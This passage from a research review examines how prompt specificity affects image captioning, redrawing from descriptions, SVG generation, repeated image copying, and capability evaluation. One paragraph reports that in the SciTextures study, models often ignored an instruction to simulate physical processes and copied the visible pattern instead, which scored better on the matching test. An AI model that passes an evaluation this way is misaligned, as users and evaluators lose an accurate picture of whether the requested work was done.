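Tao and colleagues tried to find where the loss happens. They trained simple classifiers on the output of two text encoders, which turn a caption into the numbers that guide the drawing. The classifiers still identified which model wrote a caption 94% of the time with CLIP and 99.7% with T5, which suggests that the loss comes later, during drawing. But a few characteristic words are enough to identify the model. Gemini, for instance, usually opened with the camera angle, and an encoder could preserve that opening but lose the colour of an object mentioned 100 words later.

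The study used generators that were already old when it appeared in February 2026. The researchers pooled the results of all three prompts and didn't report whether the most demanding one led to closer pictures than "Describe the image", though they could have tested this.

### Evidence from redrawn pictures

A more direct approach is to ask questions about the redrawn picture. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had the image generator Qwen-Image draw from captions written by 13 models. Other models then attempted ten sets of visual tasks with the drawings instead of the originals. The average score was 52.3 with the originals, 43.7 with drawings from the best captions, 38.8 with those from LLaVA-1.6-7B's captions, and 28.2 with those from BLIP, an older model that writes short captions.

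Replacing BLIP with LLaVA therefore raised the score by 10.6 points, and replacing LLaVA with the best captioner raised it by another 4.9. The remaining loss was greatest for text inside images. On one reading test, the score fell from 68.5 with the originals to 35.6 with the best set of drawings. It isn't clear how much of this drop came from captions omitting text and how much from the generator misspelling it.

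The same paper compares captions with the pictures drawn from them. On CaptionQA, where a model answers questions from the text, Qwen3-VL-32B's captions scored 11.9 points higher than LLaVA-1.6-7B's (70.1 against 58.2). On Tang and colleagues' own questions, which a model answers from the drawings, the difference was 2.8 points (62.6 against 59.8). The two tests use different images and questions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller gap in the drawings test is what we would expect if a generator preserves a caption's main content and drops much of the rest. The experiment compares captioning models, so it doesn't show whether a better prompt would have the same effect as a better model.

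An older experiment varied how much of each description the generator received. Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *ImageInWords*, trained a small captioning model on very detailed human descriptions and used it to describe 240 photographs. They then gave a version of Google's Imagen the first sentence of each description, then the first two, and so on. The generated images' average CLIP similarity to the original photographs was 0.861 with one sentence, 0.867 with two, 0.870 with three and 0.868 with four.

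The gain of 0.009 from the first sentence to the third is smaller than the average effect of a single edit in CompoSET (0.014). CLIP is not sensitive enough to detail to show whether the extra sentences added correct facts or only brought the general impression closer.

What a description included mattered at least as much as its length. When Garg and colleagues trained the same captioning model on a different set of human descriptions, images generated from its output never scored above 0.855, however many sentences the generator received. Images generated from a single sentence by the first model scored higher. The first model's training descriptions always opened with a summary of the whole image, so its first sentence alone gave the generator the main content.

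### Using the drawing to repair the description

Generating an image from a caption can also help reveal what the caption left out. If a caption omits a teapot's colour and the generator wrongly paints it green, the error is easy to see when the two pictures are side by side. *RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to improve captions. A model writes a caption, FLUX.1-dev generates an image from it, and GPT-4o compares that image with the original and revises the caption. The cycle then repeats.

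After two rounds, scores for captions first written by Qwen2-VL rose from 42.0% to 59.0% on CapsBench, which tests captions with questions about the image. Accuracy on relative position rose from 32.4% to 59.5%, and on colour from 48.1% to 67.1%. Further rounds added little.

Part of this gain comes from using GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the editor. On a sample of 100 images, colour accuracy rose from 44.3% to 53.0% when GPT-4o edited the captions without a drawing, and to 65.5% when it had one. People who edited the same captions reached 51.3%. The drawing therefore seems to have helped GPT-4o find errors it would otherwise have missed.

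*RICO* also tests prompt specificity. The editing prompt lists eight aspects to check, including visual details, layout, colour and text in the image. Without this guidance, overall accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.3%, and accuracy on relative position from 59.5% to 51.0%. In CaptionQA, by contrast, a list of topics made captions worse. That list set out what to write about, and some models apparently filled it in like a form. In *RICO*, the model used the list to look for differences between two pictures, then revised existing prose. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write out its analysis before revising. Accuracy fell even more, to 50.4%, when they left out that step.

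The wording of the first request mattered much less. With a different starting prompt, Qwen2-VL's initial captions scored 46.0%, but revision raised them to 57.6%, close to the result from the usual prompt.

These scores are for captions. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the last drawing was closer to the original than the first, so the method may have improved the text in ways that the generator couldn't use. *CycleCap* (2026) extends the idea by training captioning models on how well their captions and images match after a round trip through a generator. Its captions improved with little change in length. The average fell from 209 to 203 tokens for one model and rose from 176 to 199 for another.

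### Longer prompts and newer generators

Image generators have improved so quickly that older results are a limited guide to current ones. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT Image 2 scored 8.96 and Nano Banana Pro 8.65, compared with 7.64 for GPT Image 1.5, the weaker generator in the reconstruction game. The original Qwen-Image, which Tang and colleagues used, scored 3.04. Their experiment might show much less loss with a current generator.

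Some generators have had trouble with long prompts because they encode text with CLIP, which can take only 77 tokens. Wang and colleagues cite this limit in explaining why they chose FLUX.1-dev instead. A 300-word description loses most of its content before a CLIP-based generator starts drawing.

Even generators that accept long prompts may not handle them well. *Long-Text-to-Image Generation via Compositional Prompt Decomposition* (2026) tested LongAlign, a method for training generators on long text. LongAlign did well on prompts under 300 tokens, but its performance dropped by up to 30% on those over 500. When the researchers kept adding details to one prompt, a house and a yard from the early pictures gradually disappeared. The paper's own method, PRISM, which splits a long prompt into parts, kept all the key elements.

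*i1* (2026), which presents an open image generator, reports that models trained only on long captions did poorly on short prompts. With such a generator, a longer description could produce a better picture partly because it resembles the training captions, regardless of the facts it adds.

*IGenBench* (2026) covers more recent models. It tested ten generators on 600 infographics and found that longer prompts went with lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.57. Among individual models, the correlation was strongest for GPT-Image-1.5 (−0.55) and weakest for Nano Banana Pro (−0.20). The longer prompts mostly contained more data to plot, so the task was harder. A picture can also include more correct facts despite lower accuracy. For example, drawing 90% of 10 facts correctly gives 9 correct facts and 1 error, while drawing 70% of 30 facts correctly gives 21 correct facts and 9 errors.

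By October 2026, the number of properties in a prompt no longer reliably indicated its difficulty. On one type of prompt in *LogicVal* (2026), GPT-Image-2 succeeded on 80% of those with four properties and 40% of those with two. Nano Banana Pro got most prompts about single objects and simple counts completely right. Both models mostly failed when a property depended on a relationship, such as a rule that everything to the left of the teapot must be red, with GPT-Image-2 succeeding on none of these prompts and Nano Banana Pro on 20%. All these scores are multiples of 20%, which suggests that there were very few prompts of each type and that the exact figures are unreliable.

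A describer can usually convey the same scene without such rules by stating the objects, colours and positions directly, as in "Three red mugs stand to the left of a blue teapot." *GenOlympiad* (2026) deliberately uses prompts at the limit of what generators can do, so its very low scores (the highest was Nano Banana Pro's 23.9 under strict marking) are weak evidence of how well generators follow ordinary descriptions.

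### When extra words reach the picture

We can estimate when adding a fact to a description helps. Let u be the chance that the generator draws the fact correctly when the text omits it, s the chance that it does so when the text states it correctly, and q the chance that the describer states it correctly. If a false statement always leads to a false drawing, adding the fact changes the chance of drawing it correctly from u to q × s, so it helps when q × s is greater than u.

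To use invented numbers for the mug picture, a generator given "some red mugs" might draw exactly three 40% of the time. If the describer counts correctly 95% of the time and the generator follows the count 90% of the time, stating the number raises the chance to about 86%. Stating that each mug has a handle adds almost nothing, because a generator will nearly always draw handles anyway. No generator is likely to put a chip on the middle mug unprompted, so mentioning the chip helps even if both models are unreliable. But if the describer names the wrong mug, the picture gains a false detail as well as missing a true one.

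This would explain why the gains flatten out. The first words of a description usually name the main things in the picture, which a generator can easily draw but could not have predicted. Later words more often cover things that it would have drawn anyway or can't draw reliably, and describers make more mistakes in them. With a generator like LongAlign, later words can even lower s for earlier facts.

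False details may be especially harmful. In CAPEval, Liu and colleagues trained two generators on captions from ten models. Caption precision predicted how well the trained generators followed prompts, while caption coverage had no statistically significant effect. This finding concerns training data, and a generator may react differently to errors in a single prompt. Still, the result gives a describer some reason to leave out details it is only guessing at.

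Users probably benefit most from requesting the details a generator would otherwise get wrong: exact numbers, unusual colours, positions, any text, and anything odd or damaged. The description should give these near the start, in plain statements about particular objects. A general request for more detail may produce the same facts, but it may also bury them in descriptions of the lighting.

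## Does the prompt matter when the model draws the image itself?

When a model draws the image itself, the wording of the request has usually mattered less than the model's training, its tools and the steps it follows. When the model draws by writing code, writing a description of the image first improves the result slightly, and measurements from other software improve it much more. When the model outputs an image directly, an instruction to preserve the original seems to prevent some serious errors. But no wording that researchers have tried produces exact copies, or stops damage from building up when a model copies its own copies.

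### Drawing an image in code

VCode, the image-to-SVG benchmark that Lin and colleagues released in November 2025, tests each drawing with a question about the original image. The model that writes the code doesn't see the question, and GPT-4o-mini answers it from the drawing alone. The 464 questions come from three older tests: 218 from MM-Vet (everyday scenes, text and well-known subjects), 146 from MMMU (college subjects) and 100 from CV-Bench (counts, positions and distances).

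GPT-4o-mini scored 61.7 out of 100 with the original images, 46.8 with GPT-5's drawings and 41.7 with Claude-4-Opus's. Part of each score has little to do with the drawing, because GPT-4o-mini can evidently answer many of the MMMU questions with almost no help from the picture. It scored 50.0 on those questions with the originals and 43.8 with drawings by OmniSVG, which were so poor that they scored only 9.4 on MM-Vet. MM-Vet is therefore a better guide to what a drawing preserves.

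Lin and colleagues also had Claude-4-Opus work in three ways. SigLIP similarity in the table is an embedding score, like CLIP similarity.

| Method | SigLIP similarity | MM-Vet | MMMU | CV-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to code | 65.6 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 52.3 | 42.5 |
| Image to code, with extended thinking | 69.8 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 53.7 | 43.5 |
| Image to description to code | 68.5 | 43.0 | 43.2 | 55.6 | 46.4 |

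Describing the image first raised the overall score by 3.9 points, and thinking first raised it by 1.0. Both figures may be slightly too high. Lin and colleagues define the overall score as an average weighted by the number of questions, and recalculating it that way from the table's other columns yields gains of 3.3 and 0.4. The gain from describing the image then amounts to about 15 of the 464 questions, most of them from MM-Vet. The gain from thinking could easily be chance, since Claude-4-Opus's score for going straight from image to code is 41.7 in the paper's main results, 0.8 points lower than in this table.

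Lin and colleagues conclude that language is a useful intermediate step because current models are poorly adapted to writing code directly from an image. A model that goes straight to code has to decide what is in the mug picture while it works out coordinates. If it first writes "three red mugs in a row to the left of a blue teapot", it has already decided the number, colours and order, and only has to turn that description into shapes.

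However, the prompts also differ in specificity. The image-to-code prompt gives only rules about format. The description prompt asks for objects, colours, textures, positions, style and text, and explains that someone will use the description to recreate the image. The gain might come from the prompt listing this content, from the model writing a description first, or from both.

The thinking prompt also covers the main elements, colours, proportions and spatial relationships, but it hardly improved the answers. This suggests that the separate description matters more than the list of topics, though the comparison is imperfect because the thinking prompt doesn't mention text in the image. A fair test would add the description prompt's list to the plain request for code, and try a bare "Describe this image" as the first step.

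### What tools and revision add

Claude-4-Opus improved far more when Lin and colleagues gave it output from other programs than when it wrote a description first. An object detector supplied the names and positions of objects, a segmentation program supplied their outlines, and a text reader supplied any writing in the image. Names and positions raised the MM-Vet score from 37.5 to 39.7, and adding outlines raised it to 43.3. Text alone raised it to 41.5. All the tools together raised it to 54.1, a gain of 16.6 points, compared with 5.5 from the description.

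The combined gain is larger than the separate gains added together, and labels may be one reason. The prompt for the tool-assisted version lets the model write the name of a famous person, character or artwork next to its drawing. Scores on questions that need outside knowledge rose from 13.9 to about 19 with only some of the tools, but to 40.8 with all of them. One MM-Vet question asks for a short introduction to van Gogh's painting *The Starry Night*. A crude drawing with the title beside it would give GPT-4o-mini most of the information it needs to answer. The label makes the drawing more useful for answering questions but less accurate as a reproduction, because the painting itself has no caption.

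Revision brought smaller gains. The model compares its drawing with the original, lists differences in position, colour, shape and size, and rewrites the code. After two rounds without tools, MM-Vet scores rose from 37.5 to 39.5 for Claude-4-Opus, from 33.1 to 38.3 for GLM-4.5V, and from 35.0 to 36.3 for GPT-4o, which got slightly worse in the first round. When Claude-4-Opus already had all the tools, revision made almost no difference (54.2 against 54.1). Lin and colleagues didn't try a vaguer revision prompt, so although a second look helps, we can't tell whether telling the model what to look for adds anything.

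These results are about a year old. Lin and colleagues added Gemini-3-Pro to VCode in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, and reported that GPT-5.2 did worse than Gemini-3-Pro and better than Claude-4.5-Sonnet. Their announcements don't compare results with and without describing the image first, so they don't rule out that a stronger model gains less from that step.

### A detailed prompt without a control

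In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more specific prompt for drawing code. They study how to train models on tasks that take several turns, and one of their five tasks is to copy simple icons in SVG. The prompt asks the model to analyse the image and "Identify colors, dimensions, positions, and relationships between elements" before writing the code, which covers attributes and relationships but not numbers. The prompt also includes a worked example with complete code for a red circle and a blue rectangle.

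Under this prompt, the average of two similarity scores ranged from 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 0.88 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Every model got the same instructions, so the range reflects differences between the models. Without results from a plain prompt such as "Write SVG code for this image", we can't tell whether the list of properties or the example helped.

*VAGEN* includes a controlled comparison of what a model writes before its code. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately on each of five response formats. The model averaged 0.76 when it wrote only code and 0.78 when it first described what it saw. The other formats fell between these scores or matched the higher one. The format made a much larger difference in a navigation task, where the model scored 0.00 without any reasoning and 0.74 when it described its surroundings first.

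The small effect on icons is consistent with the gain in VCode. An icon contains few shapes, and training had already rewarded the model for close matches, so a written description may have been unnecessary. Similarity scores can also miss the details that VCode's questions test.

### Copying the look or modelling the process

Some requests call for a picture that resembles the original without copying it. In *SciTextures*, Eppel and Strugatski (2025) gave models photographs of patterns such as clouds, foam and cities, and asked each model to identify the process that formed the pattern and write code to simulate it. An evaluator then saw the photograph beside ten simulated images, one made from that photograph and nine from others, and tried to pick the match. As the evaluator, GPT-5 picked the right image 74% of the time for its own simulations, or 62% when all the images were grey. A human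 evaluator was right 82% of the time, and guessing would be right 10% of the time.

A good answer to this request can be a poor reproduction. In a follow-up, *Coding the Visual World*, Eppel (2026) describes how GPT-5 simulated a page of handwriting stroke by stroke. The result matched the style of the script but carried no meaning. Simulated cities often had the right general structure, such as a grid or an organic street network, but almost nothing was in the same place as in the photograph. These were reasonable simulations of how writing or cities come to look as they do, but they would have failed if the request had been to copy the page or the map.

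Eppel reports that in about half of the cases the models ignored the instruction to simulate the physics and tried to reproduce the visible pattern directly. For the cells on the surface of the sun, for example, GPT-5 drew a modified geometric tiling instead of simulating the flow of hot gas. The resulting images often looked more like the photograph than those from a real simulation, because the model had more control over their appearance.

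A model can therefore score higher on the matching test by ignoring the request. Eppel and Strugatski found that smaller models often matched the appearance better than larger ones because they tended to write simpler code that was easier to adjust. With GPT-5 as the evaluator, GPT-5-mini scored 77%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 79% and GPT-5 itself 74%. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so these gaps could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the more physical simulations did better.

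An experimenter who compares prompts has to score each output by what its prompt requested. If the original image shows a shelf with three mugs, a shelf with four is an error when the user asks for a copy, but it may be just as good when the user asks for code that generates typical shelves of pottery.

### When a model redraws what it has read

In *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a picture models preserve when they redraw it directly. They gave each model an image in the encoding it normally uses to understand pictures, and the instruction "Describe the image in detail", and had it respond with a picture. The models kept the main subject but scrambled the layout and distorted textures and colours.

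Xie and colleagues then trained the models to reproduce the original image from the same kind of input. In their examples, the trained models recovered much of the missing layout, colour and shape. In most of the models, the part that encodes the image stayed fixed during training, so the encoding must already have contained more of the layout than the models used before training. The loss happened mainly when the models generated the new image from that encoding.

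The experiment doesn't show whether a better prompt could have recovered the same information. During training, Xie and colleagues used 360 variants of the instruction so that the models wouldn't depend on one wording, but the published examples are all near-paraphrases of a request for a detailed description, and none mentions positions or numbers. The instruction is also odd for this purpose, because the models are told to describe the image but respond with a picture. An explicit request to copy the image and keep everything in its place would be an obvious alternative to test.

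Some of the failures seem impossible to fix by rewording the prompt. One model redrew a pink banana as a pink shoe, apparently because it mistook the banana for a shoe and then drew the shoe correctly. Another repeatedly left out the microwave when redrawing a picture of a microwave and a truck. It did the same when drawing from a text prompt, so it probably had difficulty drawing the two objects together.

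Training also improved pictures made from ordinary text prompts. Across four models, accuracy rose by 9.5 to 30.8 percentage points on positions and by 4.5 to 28.7 points on giving each object its own colour (a form of the binding problem), but by only 0.4 to 4.9 points on counts. If reproductions improve in the same way, they may still contain the wrong number of mugs even when the colours and layout are right.

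### Asking for an exact copy

In *Banana100*, Nano Banana Pro cropped pictures even though the prompt asked for an exact replica. At the highest output resolution, it reduced an image of 5632 by 3072 pixels to 5632 by 3008. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model can produce only certain sizes, in which case no wording of the prompt could have prevented this loss.

Other models have this problem too. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single direct request for a local edit can make Qwen-Image-Edit redraw the whole scene, including areas that should have stayed the same.

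The best-controlled test of prompt wording comes from image restoration, where the model has to remove blur and noise without otherwise changing the picture. Sun, Yin and Dong (2026) wrote twelve prompts and tried each on 35 damaged images in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* Half the prompts included an instruction about fidelity, such as "preserving the original content and scene structure". The prompts also varied in length, with half short and half somewhat longer.

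This instruction reduced serious errors, such as added objects, badly distorted shapes and colour added to a black-and-white photograph. Prompts without it produced 12 such errors in 210 outputs, and prompts with it produced 3 in 210. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were few errors and every prompt was tested on the same 35 images. The effect is plausible, though, because a request to "enhance" a picture allows the model to make some changes, and the fidelity instruction rules out many of them.

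The pixel-level results are less clear. The table shows peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on mean squared error. A higher PSNR means a closer match to the undamaged image. Each range covers the three wordings in a group.

| Prompt length | Without fidelity instruction | With fidelity instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Short, 26–30 words | 22.5 (22.0 to 22.9) | 23.2 (23.0 to 23.4) |
| Long, 34–47 words | 23.0 (22.7 to 23.2) | 22.9 (22.3 to 23.3) |

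The fidelity instruction helped the short prompts and made little difference to the long ones. Sun and colleagues also report that long prompts did better on average, but by only 0.07 in PSNR, while wordings within one group varied by up to 1.0. The long prompts were not much longer than the short ones, so this is a weak test of whether length matters.

The short prompt with the worst PSNR had the best scores for visual quality. Those scores are calculated from the output alone, so a sharp and attractive picture can score well even if it no longer matches the original. A user who judged the result without the original at hand could also miss the mismatch.

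None of the twelve prompts lists what a particular picture contains. The fidelity instruction states a standard, so a user can add it without knowing anything about the image. These prompts don't test whether naming the contents, as in "keep all three mugs and the chip in the middle one", would help more. Such a prompt would also give the model facts about the image.

### Copies of copies

Small errors become easier to see when a model copies its own output. In *Banana100*, Tang and colleagues copied each of twelve pictures this way for 100 steps, and repeated the process five times. Noise was obvious after about five to ten steps. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* describes faster damage in the same model, with flaws visible under magnification after one edit, stray lines and a slight colour shift after two, and severe loss of detail from the third onwards.

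Tang and colleagues also varied the wording of the request, but the noise persisted. In some runs, they told the model to remove noise at every step. After 20 steps, the pictures had a green tint and had lost texture with or without this instruction. Summaries of the model's reasoning described attempts to clean up the image, so the model apparently processed the instruction but could not carry it out. Tang and colleagues judged the effect of wording by eye and reported no score for each version, so they could have missed a small difference.

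In a different procedure, the model reduced the picture to simple patches of colour, extracted its edges, and then rebuilt a realistic picture from both. This removed the noise, but after several rounds the results hardly preserved the original content. Mirroring a picture twice or rotating it four times by 90 degrees should restore it, but the model often failed to carry out the operation, and quality fell much as it did with plain copying.

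Some of the errors come from the model's internal code for pictures, which a prompt doesn't control. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) explains that converting a picture into this code and back doesn't return exactly the same picture, and that repeating the conversion accumulates artifacts. Even if a model followed the request perfectly and changed nothing in the code, the conversion would introduce some errors.

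Other models degrade images in different ways. In shorter runs of 20 steps, Tang and colleagues found that Nano Banana 2 Fast added wrinkles along the outlines of objects, FLUX.2 [dev] scattered dots over them, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and copied objects from the right of the picture onto the left. In an example from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 largely preserved a scene through two rounds of corrections to the characters' hands, but coloured speckles and blocks appeared in the third round and then spread to the background, hair and clothing. None of these tests includes newer image models such as GPT-Image-2.5 and Qwen-Image-3.0, which appear in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) and may copy better.

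An automated system may not detect the damage. The summaries of Nano Banana Pro's reasoning first mentioned noise or artifacts after an average of 20 to 37 steps, depending on the picture. Tang and colleagues tried 23 automatic quality measures, and only two consistently detected the decline. BRISQUE, a widely used measure on which lower scores are better, fell from 34.1 for a clean picture to −9.8 after 20 copies. An experimenter who used it to compare prompts could therefore choose the one that degraded the picture most.

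Avoiding repeated copying works better than rewording the request. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* recommends putting every requirement into a single prompt and starting from the original image. When an edit affects only part of a picture, Jiang and colleagues use software to keep every pixel outside the permitted area identical to the original. Choosing that area is still difficult. When a program chose it automatically, without further checks, 48% of edits changed a face or text that should have been protected. Adding separate checks on each proposed edit reduced the figure to 2%.

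## What does a gain from a better prompt show about capability?

If a better prompt raises a model's score, the model could already do more than the earlier score suggested, because changing the prompt doesn't change the model. This holds only if the new prompt didn't supply the answers and the higher score wasn't luck. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because another prompt might have raised the score.

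### What success and failure show

Let S(m, p) be model m's expected score under prompt p, such as the share of an image's facts that its description contains. If testers vary only the prompt, the model's capability is the highest score that any suitable prompt would produce:

C(m) = max S(m, p), taken over all suitable prompts p

It follows that S(m, p) ≤ C(m) for every suitable prompt, so a score sets only a lower limit on capability. Suppose a model's recall on the mug picture is 0.3 with "Describe this" and 0.8 with a request for attributes, relationships and numbers. Its capability is then at least 0.8, and the score from the vague prompt understated it by at least 0.5. If recall had been 0.3 with both prompts, it might still have been 0.8 with a third.

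The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It would occasionally describe the mugs perfectly, but nobody would conclude that it can describe images. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes reasoning, therefore counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the chance of success exceeds a set threshold. The right threshold depends on the purpose. Harding and Sharadin note that even a single success may cause concern when the output is harmful.

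A model can also succeed reliably without doing the task. In another of their examples, a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly replies "57", but it could have done so without adding. To detect this, they suggest making one change that should alter the answer and another that shouldn't. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 will change its answer to 58, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" will leave it at 57.

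The same test works for the mugs. The tester can keep the prompt and add a fourth mug to the picture, then restore the picture and reword the prompt. A model that counts the mugs should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second. The test is easier to apply to one fact at a time than to a whole description, because almost any visible change to the picture should alter a complete description.

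### Three explanations for a gain

Suppose a model answers "Describe this" with "some mugs and a teapot", but gives all ten facts when the prompt is more specific. There are three likely explanations, and more than one may apply:

- **The vague request allowed a loose copy.** The model gave a reasonable short description because nobody had asked for an exact one.
- **The model had the information and left it out.** It could tell that there were three mugs but didn't treat the number as worth mentioning, even in a description meant for redrawing.
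- **The prompt gave the answer away.** It mentioned "the three red mugs", and the model repeated the phrase.

Each explanation has its own control:

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The vague request allowed a loose copy | State the purpose without naming any kind of fact: "Describe this so that someone could redraw it exactly" | The missing facts appear |
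| The model had the information and left it out | Ask neutral questions about the omitted facts, with the picture in view: "How many mugs are there?" | The answers are correct |
| The prompt gave the answer away | Keep the prompt but change the picture or remove it | The reply still contains the original facts |

If the vague request allowed a loose copy, the model wasn't attempting a faithful reproduction, so its short reply doesn't count as a failure to produce one. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Testers should therefore set aside replies that aren't attempts, but be wary of conclusions that rest on the few that remain.

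Models can often answer direct questions about details that their descriptions omit. In CaptionQA, models answered many more questions correctly from the image than a reader could from their captions. If a model describes a picture without giving the number of mugs, then answers correctly when asked, it can count them. It may have already worked out the number and left it out of the description, or the question may have led it to process the picture differently.

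*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates the stages in another way, using AI agents that have to share information. Software took over one half of the exchange, so any remaining failure came from the other half. When the software made the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 achieved more than 90% of the best possible performance. In the ordinary version, the main problem for o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini was that they didn't send information when another agent asked for it.

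Direct questions do something similar for images by specifying what to mention. A tester could also remove the need for perception by giving the model a complete written list of the picture's facts along with the request "Describe this". If the model still wrote "some mugs", poor perception could not explain the omission.

Here is how the controls might work together, using invented results for 100 pictures of identical objects:

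| Request | Pictures with the correct number |
|---|---|
| "Describe this" | 30 |
| The same, with the purpose stated | 55 |
| The same, with the purpose stated and a request for numbers | 85 |
| A direct question about the number | 90 |
| A direct question with the picture hidden | 20 |

Stating the purpose accounts for 25 points of the 55-point gain from the vaguest request to the most specific description, and asking for numbers accounts for the other 30. When the pictures are hidden, the model guesses correctly 20% of the time. If it counts k of the 100 pictures correctly and guesses the rest at that rate, then k + 0.2 × (100 − k) = 85, so k is about 81. Luck would explain only about four of the 85 correct numbers.

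### Competence and performance

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect a language model of performing well without the underlying ability, or competence, but often treat a failure in performance as proof that the competence is missing.

One of their examples closely resembles the problem of vague prompts. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled grammar in deeply nested sentences better than language models did. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

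A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation, for example when it must answer immediately instead of working in steps. Or one internal process may interfere with another, as seems to have happened in the counting experiments described earlier. Models that had repeated a false number from the prompt usually gave the true one after researchers disabled a few attention heads.

The danger is that a defender of a model can blame any failure on performance rather than capability. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that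 the shuffled version requires counting positions, which is a separate skill.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a failure counts against a model's competence if its cause lies in the parts of the system that produce the successes, but not if it lies elsewhere. This makes the question empirical, but testers rarely have the necessary access to a model's internals. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) offers a more practical criterion for language, in which the probabilities a model assigns to sentences reflect its competence and its replies to prompts reflect its performance. However, many commercial models don't provide access to those probabilities, and a model that assigns a high probability to "three mugs" might still be unable to write an orderly description of a crowded scene.

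The answer also depends on which ability the tester wants to measure. Omitting the number of mugs is weak evidence about whether a model can perceive what an image contains, because deciding what to mention is a separate demand. But deciding what to mention is part of the ability to write complete descriptions on request.

A fair comparison between people and models would give both the same request. A person who heard only "describe this" might also say "some red mugs and a teapot". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should excuse people's slips as performance errors but count models' slips as evidence of incompetence.

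### Which prompt should count?

Some researchers prefer to test every model with the same ordinary prompts. HELM, a large evaluation project begun in 2022, does this and deliberately avoids "model-specific incantations". Its creators regard prompts as part of user behavior. On this view, if most people type "describe this", the score for that prompt shows what they will get, and a much better result from a carefully written prompt is of little use to them.

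Harding and Sharadin object that the same prompt can hold one model back more than another. They would compare models, each under the conditions that suit it best, excluding conditions where a model succeeds just by repeating information from the prompt.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) provides some evidence that models benefit from different prompts. Khan gave OpenAI models school mathematics problems with two prompts, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that added rules, including a ban on outside common sense. For GPT-4o, the rules raised accuracy from 93% to 97%. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice with the plain prompt, but not with the rules.

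For GPT-5, the rules lowered accuracy from 96.36% to 94.00%. A tester who used only the rules might therefore have ranked GPT-4o above GPT-5, although GPT-5 scored higher with the plain prompt. GPT-4o's gain was four problems out of 100 and could be due to chance. GPT-5's errors rose from 48 to 79 out of 1,317, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the model identifier Khan gives for GPT-5 includes a date in October 2024, months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced these results.

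A third view is that needing a careful prompt is itself a limitation. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim interprets o3-mini's dependence on explicit prompts as a weakness in abstract reasoning and self-direction. For images, how serious this limitation is depends on what the user has to know. "Give the number and condition of each object" works for any picture, so an app could add it to every request. But if a model reports the chip only when someone asks about the middle mug, it doesn't help a person who can't see the picture and doesn't know about the chip.

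These views mostly apply to different questions. An app developer with a fixed prompt needs the score for that prompt, while a safety tester worried about determined users needs the best score those users could achieve. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment. A perfect content filter would stop a system from producing hate speech, but the model behind the filter would still be capable of writing it. The gap between the ordinary score and the best one is also useful because it shows how much the result depends on the user's skill.

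### Does specificity help outside images?

More specific prompts can also help with text, but the two studies that test this most directly have conflicting results. Kim varies how much detail a problem contains, while a thesis by Schreiter varies how narrow in meaning the problem's words are.

The overall gains that Kim found hide large differences between subjects. The study used six problems of each kind, and its vaguest versions averaged 57 tokens, compared with 124 for the most detailed:

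| Kind of problem | Gain from vague to detailed | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.36 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Understanding code | +0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Common sense | +0.08 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Decision-making | +0.02 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Kim concludes that guidance matters most when a task needs exact steps. But the pattern is equally consistent with the vague versions having left out facts, since missing details can matter less in a common-sense question than in a mathematics problem. With six problems of each kind and no confidence intervals, the two smallest gains could easily be zero.

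The study also shows that low scores on vague prompts were partly due to weak elicitation. On the vaguest problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.72 when Kim added "Let's think step by step", and to 0.75 when the most common of five answers counted as the result. Neither change adds information about the problem. Detail still helped when the models had five attempts, but the gain was smaller. It was 0.16 for GPT-4, compared with 0.23 for a single plain attempt, and 0.31 for o3-mini, compared with 0.34.

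Schreiter (2024), in *Prompt Engineering*, a thesis that appeared online in May 2025, tested whether narrower words help. Software replaced a third, two-thirds or all of the replaceable nouns or verbs in a question with related words of low, medium or high specificity. "Dog", for instance, might become "poodle". The score for a word is

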